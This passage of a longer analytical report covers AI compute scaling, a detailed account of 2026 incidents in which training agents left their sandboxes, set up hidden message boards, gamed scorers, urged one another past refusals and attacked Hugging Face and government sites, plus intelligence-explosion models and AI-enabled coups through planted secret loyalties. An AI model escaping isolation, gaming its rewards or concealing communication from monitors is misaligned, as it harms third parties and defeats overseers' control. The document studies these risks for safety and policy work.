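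DeepMind's own model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, and the formula gives it an error of 1.94. For a model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments, which takes about 50 times as much compute, the formula gives 1.83. That drop means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct fragment rises from about 14% to 16%. If a developer divides extra compute sensibly between size and data, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error above 1.69. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got different constants, so these figures are only illustrative.

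Such small gains matter because some fragments are very hard to predict. To predict the answer at the end of a calculation, or the line that fixes a faulty program, a model more or less has to work it out. But L is an average over all kinds of text, and any particular skill is irrelevant to most of it, so a model could become much better at finding security flaws while L barely changed. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that comes later.

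### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, one of their examples, versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply.

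A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and is wrong if any step is wrong. A steady improvement at each step then looks like a leap:

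| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give credit for partly correct answers, the improvement was smooth.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but this is only partly reassuring because many tasks that matter outside a test, such as getting a program to run or carrying out a break-in, also either succeed or fail. The scoring also doesn't explain every case. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit.

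Forecasts of particular abilities have had mixed results. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth. On another test, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do it without that training. The predictions held for models with up to four times the compute, which is about ten months' growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

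There is now less disagreement about the word "emergent" than about the practical problem of prediction. A developer can forecast an ability reasonably well if someone has thought of a test for it and smaller models already show some sign of it, but this doesn't help with behaviour nobody thought to test for.

### Why harm can come before release

During reinforcement learning, language models increasingly work as agents with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The developer gives the model a task inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and lets it work, sometimes for hours, before scoring the attempt. The model therefore already acts on real machines inside the company's network during training.

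Tests for dangerous abilities create a further risk. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators have to switch off some of the safeguards that would make it refuse. The company may therefore run a version of the model before release that has fewer safeguards than the one customers will use.

The scoring can also encourage bad behaviour. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. If a task is impossible because someone set it up incorrectly, cheating is the only way to score. If the training procedure can't detect the cheating, it makes cheating more common.

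### The training runs of May and June 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes accidents in reinforcement learning runs for several research models that the company never planned to release. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, dates the first sign to 8 May. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying for a long time and eventually attacked a shared internal service, without success.

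On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they could now exchange messages through the service. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't learn how significant the messages were.

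Training rewarded some of this conduct. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp. The website it was using had no way to set one, so the agent took control of its own machine and changed the time. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the runs that produced the model behind the July attack. Unauthorised messages stayed about as common, but more of them were serious, such as those in which agents shared data. OpenAI thinks the messaging grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together through an approved tool.

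OpenAI had another chance to step in on 27 June, when a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. Some tasks turned out to be impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in.

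The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. OpenAI started tens of thousands of supposedly isolated agents on ExploitGym. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board, and more than 50 others joined within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

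The agents found a way early on to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed, based on a published paper about the test, that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked another company mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to look for answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

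The agents were fairly well organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. The agents also persuaded one another to go further. OpenAI describes one that wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and stopped, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part and left the board.

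Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion on 20 July and announced the connection the next day.

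METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so numerous and long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation independently supports the numbers for July, but it did not cover the events in training during May, so the explanation of how training encouraged the behaviour comes only from OpenAI.

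### The August pause

OpenAI responded immediately by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August, according to the company's September post *Path to Astra*.

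OpenAI paused training partly because of the July attack and partly because it had found that Astra, then an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level in the company's internal safety rules. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra took no part in the July attack. The safety rules had already committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

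This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. By holding back the largest run while it tested safeguards on smaller ones, OpenAI treated size as a source of risk, which is close to what Altair recommended in 2012.

### The incident of 20 September

The next failure did almost no damage. An agent in a training run had to identify a person from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent's search tool returned unrelated results. The agent then began testing its network access, reached a public chatbot outside the company and, after a trial question, sent it 18 more.

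*OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a wire story carried by NDTV, dates the start of the pause to 2 September, which appears to be a mistake. OpenAI's own report gives 20 September, and the Indian news agency ANI quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began.

OpenAI had based the run on a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It relied on the claims that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first claim was false. The second held up better, since an alert did reach a human reviewer. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

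OpenAI said that its scoring already penalised what the agent did, so the reward wasn't at fault in this case. A penalty comes after an action and makes it less likely in later attempts, which is too late if one attempt can do serious harm.

OpenAI stopped that run and decided not to resume training that model. On 25 September it announced a wider pause, covering all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The company expects to have to pause again.

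Before resuming frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and the company repaired the weaknesses they found. It said none of these gave agents an easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now bars internet access during this training and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In a separate review earlier that year, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

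### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the news agency Anadolu reported. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident and said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In a much vaguer disclosure, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

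While the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a simulated network, the model took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet. According to OpenAI, the institute said one possible cause was that nobody had explicitly told the model what it could do on the internet.

### How much was due to scale

OpenAI's technical report attributes the July attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". This is hard to accept after the September incident, the government websites and the notices to more than 100 organisations, which show that the contributing events were not rare, even if their combination in July may have been.

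Large amounts of compute contributed both during training and during the test. Training had produced models that could find previously unknown security flaws. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would probably have done so only inside its sandbox. During the test, agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

Having many agents also made an accident more likely, much as Altair's general argument predicts, although agents running the same model aren't independent. Only one agent had to find a way to communicate, because the others could then read what it had written. OpenAI admits that it is difficult to make sure every task in a very large training run can be solved in the intended way.

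Faulty tasks had a particularly strong effect. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one that some model had solved. A developer could remove such tasks, or reward a model for reporting that it was stuck, without using a smaller computer.

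Model size also doesn't seem to have been decisive. The research model that led the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part. The research model was unusually persistent, and it had trained during the weeks when agents were already using the first message board. This isn't a controlled comparison, since OpenAI hasn't said how many agents each model ran, but it suggests that what the training rewarded mattered more than how much training there was.

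Weak safeguards let the agents break in. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a service, and the monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that using the instructions and software from its public products could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. These estimates come from the company's own tests, which it designed after it knew what had happened. But even a tenfold reduction would make attacks much less likely without requiring a smaller model.

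Scale seems to explain how far the agents got, while poorly designed tasks and rewards and weak isolation explain why they started and why nobody stopped them. These causes are partly connected, because a more capable model finds mistakes in its environment that a weaker one would miss. An unchanged environment that was safe for last year's model may therefore be unsafe for this year's.

### What OpenAI now asks for before a run continues

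OpenAI used to concentrate its safety checks on the period before release, but it now wants stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training. Before its largest run, it did smaller runs and tests to see how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. After September, it also required further attempts to break the system and proof that the gap was closed. Neither of its August posts specifies how much evidence is enough, so an outsider can't tell whether a run has passed.

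OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by Astra. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computation. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. The September run went on for about two and a half hours.

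Much of this depends on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. In July that reasoning was remarkably frank, even about attempts to deceive the scorer. Forlini cites research, some by Anthropic, showing that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

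OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. If a run used 10^26 FLOP to generate its agents' attempts, checking them would take another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, not much less than the estimate for training Doubao-pro. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer would have to make the monitored part of the run about a sixth smaller. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that is equivalent to a delay of about six weeks.

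## Running many copies of an AI at once

After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run a great many copies of it. The amount of compute therefore determines how many copies can work at once, as well as how capable each one is. If the copies do AI research, they might speed up the development of better models, which might then do the research faster still.

### How many copies a cluster can run

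To produce one word fragment, or token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and engineers call these the active weights. Take a model with 10^11 active weights that writes 50 tokens a second, running on 100,000 H100s. Their peak speed is 10^20 FLOP/s, and suppose they achieve 10% of it:

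2 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 50 tokens per second = 10^13 FLOP/s per copy

10^20 FLOP/s × 0.1 ÷ 10^13 FLOP/s per copy = 10^6 copies

So the cluster could run about a million copies, and Colossus 2 about 15 million. Utilisation is usually lower than in training because the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory.

Anyone who can train a large model can also run many copies of it. Training takes three times as many operations per token as running the model, so the compute that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens could generate 30 trillion tokens. If a cluster did that training in 100 days at 40% utilisation, it could then run about 17,000 copies at 10% utilisation, each generating about 50 tokens per second. The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size.

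The figure of a million copies does not account for memory. Copies on the same chips share one set of weights, but each needs its own space for the text it is working on. The cluster's 8,000 terabytes of fast memory come to 8 gigabytes per copy, before subtracting the space taken up by the weights. If each token of text takes up 0.3 megabytes, which is plausible for a model of this size, a copy fills its share after about 27,000 tokens. An agent on a long programming task might need 100,000 tokens, and the cluster has room for only about 270,000 such agents. Each would also run more slowly, because the model has to compare every new token with more earlier text.

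A copy of an AI isn't equivalent to a human worker. It can work all 168 hours of the week and writes far faster than anyone types, but it may need thousands of tokens of reasoning for something a person sees immediately, and it often has to wait for a program to finish. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a thousand of them may all miss the same mistake. They can divide up work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

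AI companies still run far fewer than a million agents internally. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. If they ran on the model in the example, they would need only about 3,000 H100s. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but even one ten times larger would need only 30,000 H100s. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Until June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people.

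Nobody can read everything that so many agents do. Anthropic says that an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and about 50 of them reach a human.

### Research that speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Recent versions of the argument focus on algorithmic efficiency. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. When that work is AI research, the next improvement may come sooner.

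But it may also be harder to find. Economists compare the two effects with a number r, the return to research effort. Roughly, if doubling the total research effort so far doubles efficiency r times, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a formula for the change in speed, assuming that AI does all the research and the stock of compute stays fixed:

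time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. It is below 1 when they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for results. Suppose p is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. The table uses the lowest, middle and highest values of r that Davidson and Houlden consider, along with the dividing line at 1:

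| r | Each doubling takes | Time for the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 68% longer than the last | 15 years |
| 1 | the same time as the last | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 6% less time than the last | 17 days |
| 3.6 | 22% less time than the last | 2.5 days |

Depending on r, progress could range from a near-standstill to a thousandfold gain within months. Davidson and Houlden are about 60% confident that r is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but warns that the data are limited. The number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together in the past, so it is hard to tell how much progress extra researchers would have made without more compute.

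### How fast a software-driven acceleration might be

In work published with the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They ran the simulation many times, drawing three uncertain quantities from wide ranges: r, the initial speed-up in software progress (2 to 32 times, with a median of 8), and how much further efficiency could improve before reaching a limit (a million to 10^16 times). In the simulation, r falls as efficiency approaches the limit, so the acceleration eventually ends.

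They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, with about half the progress coming from better software and half from more compute. Because the simulation adds no compute, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

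The number of copies would grow even without new chips. Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, of what a millionfold gain in efficiency might bring. In his estimate, a company that started with 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed would end up with 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed, and each would also be much more capable.

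They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. Holding compute fixed makes the forecast conservative, since companies would presumably keep buying chips. But the scenario assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which have strong commercial reasons to hurry, paused some training in the summer of 2026.

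### Experiments as the bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and that most of the rest went to experiments. A million extra researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How serious this is depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute are equally important at first. The amount of labour then rises while compute stays fixed. A standard formula gives these increases in research output:

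| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | 250,000× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour almost stops helping once output has doubled. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so in their model extra labour always helps, though each addition helps less than the last.

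*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In the basic model, labour could readily replace compute. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced systems, the two were complements, meaning that each is of limited use without more of the other. The second model makes sense if researchers can only trust a new method after testing it at close to full scale, because each useful experiment then needs more compute every year. If small experiments are informative enough, the first model may be closer to the truth. Data from four companies over eleven years aren't enough to decide between them.

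There is also evidence that some improvements work mainly on large models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which estimated that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training rose 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

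C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, better algorithms raise C until it reaches 100, and after that they do nothing. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected larger runs. With a fixed stock of chips, people or AIs would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small ones.

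Tasks that AI can't do are another possible bottleneck. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster, no matter how many copies were running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes between getting more AI labour from each chip and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction matters because running more copies doesn't make each copy more capable. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

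### What extra agent work achieves

METR has measured how far spending more on agents can replace human researchers on one small problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500, though it called this figure very uncertain.

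METR then let six AI models look for further gains, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. Each could spend up to $10,000 on computing and other costs, according to The Decoder. The agents found some cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low branches. More robots of the same height would clear those branches sooner but still couldn't reach the rest of the fruit.

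A more capable model would find more improvements, so the results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. The contest is also unusually easy to score, which should favour agents, and people had already found many of the easiest improvements before the test began.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic calculated the share from internal messages and documents. It found no area in which Claude worked without people.

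That measures who does the work, and the pace of progress could have changed much less. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, made them about four times as productive. But the company found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, and estimated that a doubling would require about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's evidence, says that the scores of Anthropic's models had started to rise faster but that the company credited human research for this. A model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help the model gives to research would only appear in the scores of later models.

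Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes how Anthropic converts researchers' productivity into the pace of progress. Redwood guesses that making researchers five times as fast would double the pace, whereas Anthropic's figures imply that this would take a gain of about forty times. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to a doubling, and it is more likely that the staff overestimated the gain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an earlier Anthropic report, also noted that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It added that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

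Cunningham and colleagues asked how large the gain would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × rise in research effort per unit of capability × rise in capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They put the return to research at 1, because both efficiency and research effort had been roughly tripling each year. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

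The observed gain seems to be smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for skilled programmers. Even if the whole fourfold gain is real, it works out to 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain over the same 16 points would have been more than ninefold.

The average may not reflect a recent rise, though. If research effort doubled over the latest five points alone, it would meet the 15% condition. The result also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year but cite another of tenfold. With the tenfold figure and their other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% they calculate. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted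 to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, the return to research has fallen and the threshold is higher.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their figures suggest that AI progress doesn't yet speed up further AI progress enough to keep accelerating, but the margin is too small, and the survey evidence too poor, to be confident that this will hold for the next generation of models.

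OpenAI's figures also show that people still direct much of the agents' work. In the six months it studied, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. The company says compute already limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Whether more compute makes an acceleration likelier

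In Davidson and Houlden's model, r doesn't depend on the size of the compute stock. A company with ten times the chips could run ten times as many copies and experiments, which would speed up every stage of the acceleration, but r would stay on the same side of 1. If progress grew only with the square root of parallel effort, it would be about three times as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. In its simplest model, raising the basic productivity of research speeds up progress but doesn't change whether one improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

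If labour can't replace experiments, however, a larger stock of chips would make a long acceleration more likely, because progress would continue further before it ran out of compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output on a fixed set of chips can at most double, however much labour is added, and ten times the chips raises that ceiling tenfold. In the extreme formula for algorithms that need large training runs, ten times the training compute raises the ceiling on capability a hundredfold. Continued growth in the stock would make a long acceleration even more likely.

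Revenue from better AI could help pay for more chips. This feedback loop is slower than one that runs only through software, because it requires building factories, power supplies and data centres. Epoch AI notes that within a few years the leading laboratories may use so much of the world's compute that their growth depends much more closely on global chip production.

More compute could also matter when an AI first becomes capable of research. A developer with few chips might train such an AI but be unable to run enough copies to replace its staff, while a developer with a large cluster could put thousands of copies to work on the first day. This is one form of compute overhang. After that, extra chips might only make the work cheaper or duplicate it, as in the NanoGPT test, where spending more on the same agents soon produced little more.

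The case that more compute makes research faster is therefore stronger than the case that it makes a self-sustaining acceleration more likely. Faster research could still be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden gains would leave less time to develop safeguards and could give one company or government a large lead over the rest, which might help it seize power. Copies of an AI can also work on safety, but Anthropic devoted only about 6% of its AI research compute to safety in a sample week in July 2026. The company cautions that safety research may need less compute than training does.

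Slowing one part of AI development may not slow the whole. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the number of chips it assigned to reinforcement learning for models of that class fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

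## Deliberate misuse of concentrated computing power

A government or company with a large lead in AI might use that lead to seize power, or use its computers to break the encryption that protects other people's secrets. Neither fits Altair's definition of a computation hazard. The role of compute is much easier to measure in breaking encryption, where it can be partly worked out with simple arithmetic, than in seizing power.

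### Why coups need people

In August 1991, a group that included the heads of the KGB, the defence ministry and the interior ministry tried to take over the Soviet Union. They had tanks in the middle of Moscow. But an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, some tank crews joined the defenders, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection. As Davidson explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), people staging a coup without AI need soldiers who will follow orders, officials who will keep working and a public that will tolerate them. Any of these people can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, a very small group, or even one person, might be able to take over an established democracy.

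In the simplest case, a head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that answer only to the head of state. Many armies require soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders, but an AI system trained only to obey its commander would carry them out.

A less visible route is to give AI systems a secret loyalty. Someone with access to training could make a model behave normally until it had a chance to help that person take power. Armies and ministries might then install the model without knowing about the loyalty. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, the model could also pass the loyalty on to them, and fewer people would be able to notice.

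Davidson and his co-authors also worry that the leaders of an AI project could keep its best model to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military networks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model and gradually turn it to their own ends. It also warns that a company could match a state in intelligence analysis and cyberweapons without facing the same democratic checks.

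### Which steps need a lot of compute

Replacing officials with AI takes a lot of compute, but no more than the largest companies already have. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could run about 270,000 agents on long tasks. If they worked all 168 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as 1.1 million people with 40-hour jobs. The US federal government employs roughly two million civilians, so two such clusters could work about as many hours, though not necessarily as competently. Replacing soldiers with armed drones depends more on factories than on data centres, because a drone can run a small model on its own chip.

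Planting a secret loyalty may take very little compute. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The following year, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. A model with 13 billion weights needed about the same number as one with 600 million, although it was trained on far more text.

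Reacting to a trigger phrase is much simpler than recognising a chance to help a particular person seize power, so these experiments show only that hidden behaviour is possible and can be planted with few resources. Compute matters indirectly, because so few organisations can afford to train the most capable models that one compromised model could end up in many ministries at once.

Exclusive access depends most on concentrated compute. Only an organisation with a large cluster can train a leading model, and it can then run many copies on one plan. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so this could happen in few places. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that someone who stole the model could also use it to seize power. But thieves with the weights and a few hundred chips could run far fewer copies than the company.

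### Whether it would work

Current AI systems can't patrol a city or arrest members of parliament, and armies take years to buy equipment, so a coup by AI soldiers is unlikely soon. These limits offer less protection against a coup that starts with human soldiers and uses AI for the planning, surveillance and administration that would otherwise need thousands of willing officials.

Another obstacle is that an AI skilled at planning a coup is less useful if the courts, the army and competing companies have equally capable AI. The argument is therefore strongest if someone gains a large lead, perhaps through AI research that speeds itself up. Davidson and Houlden's simulation suggests that such an acceleration is fairly likely once AI can replace a company's researchers, but evidence from inside the companies doesn't yet show one.

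Data centres are easy to find and switch off. A company that turned against its government would rely on a few large buildings, a power supply that others could cut and often another company's machines, so there is good reason to doubt that it could succeed alone. These weaknesses offer little protection against a head of state, who already commands the people who would switch the data centres off.

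The plotters would also have to trust their AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company although nobody had told them to, and a coup would give an AI with aims of its own a good opportunity to pursue them. Plotters who had replaced their soldiers and officials with AI systems would have nobody left to keep those systems in check. This might deter a sensible plotter, but it increases the risk to everyone else, because a failed attempt could leave the AI in charge.

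### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup. A military system, for example, should obey the law and not just whoever heads the chain of command. This would restore something like the soldier's right to refuse illegal orders. It is hard to decide what counts as a coup, however, because both sides in a constitutional crisis usually claim to be defending the constitution.

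Rules of this kind are useless if a company's leaders can train a version of the model without them. The paper therefore also recommends audits for secret loyalties, strong protection against tampering, and limits on who can use a model that has no safeguards. The audits are hard to carry out because the auditor doesn't know which person or situation would trigger the disloyal behaviour. Keeping records of how senior staff use the most capable models might be more practical, provided those staff can't delete them.

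Other proposals would spread AI capability among more groups. An army could buy its systems from several suppliers, so that one compromised model wouldn't control everything, and a developer could give legislators and outside experts access to the models its own leaders use. But wider access makes other kinds of misuse easier. By contrast, putting all advanced AI into one secure national project would reduce the risks of theft and careless development but give more power to whoever ran the project.

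### What brute force can't do

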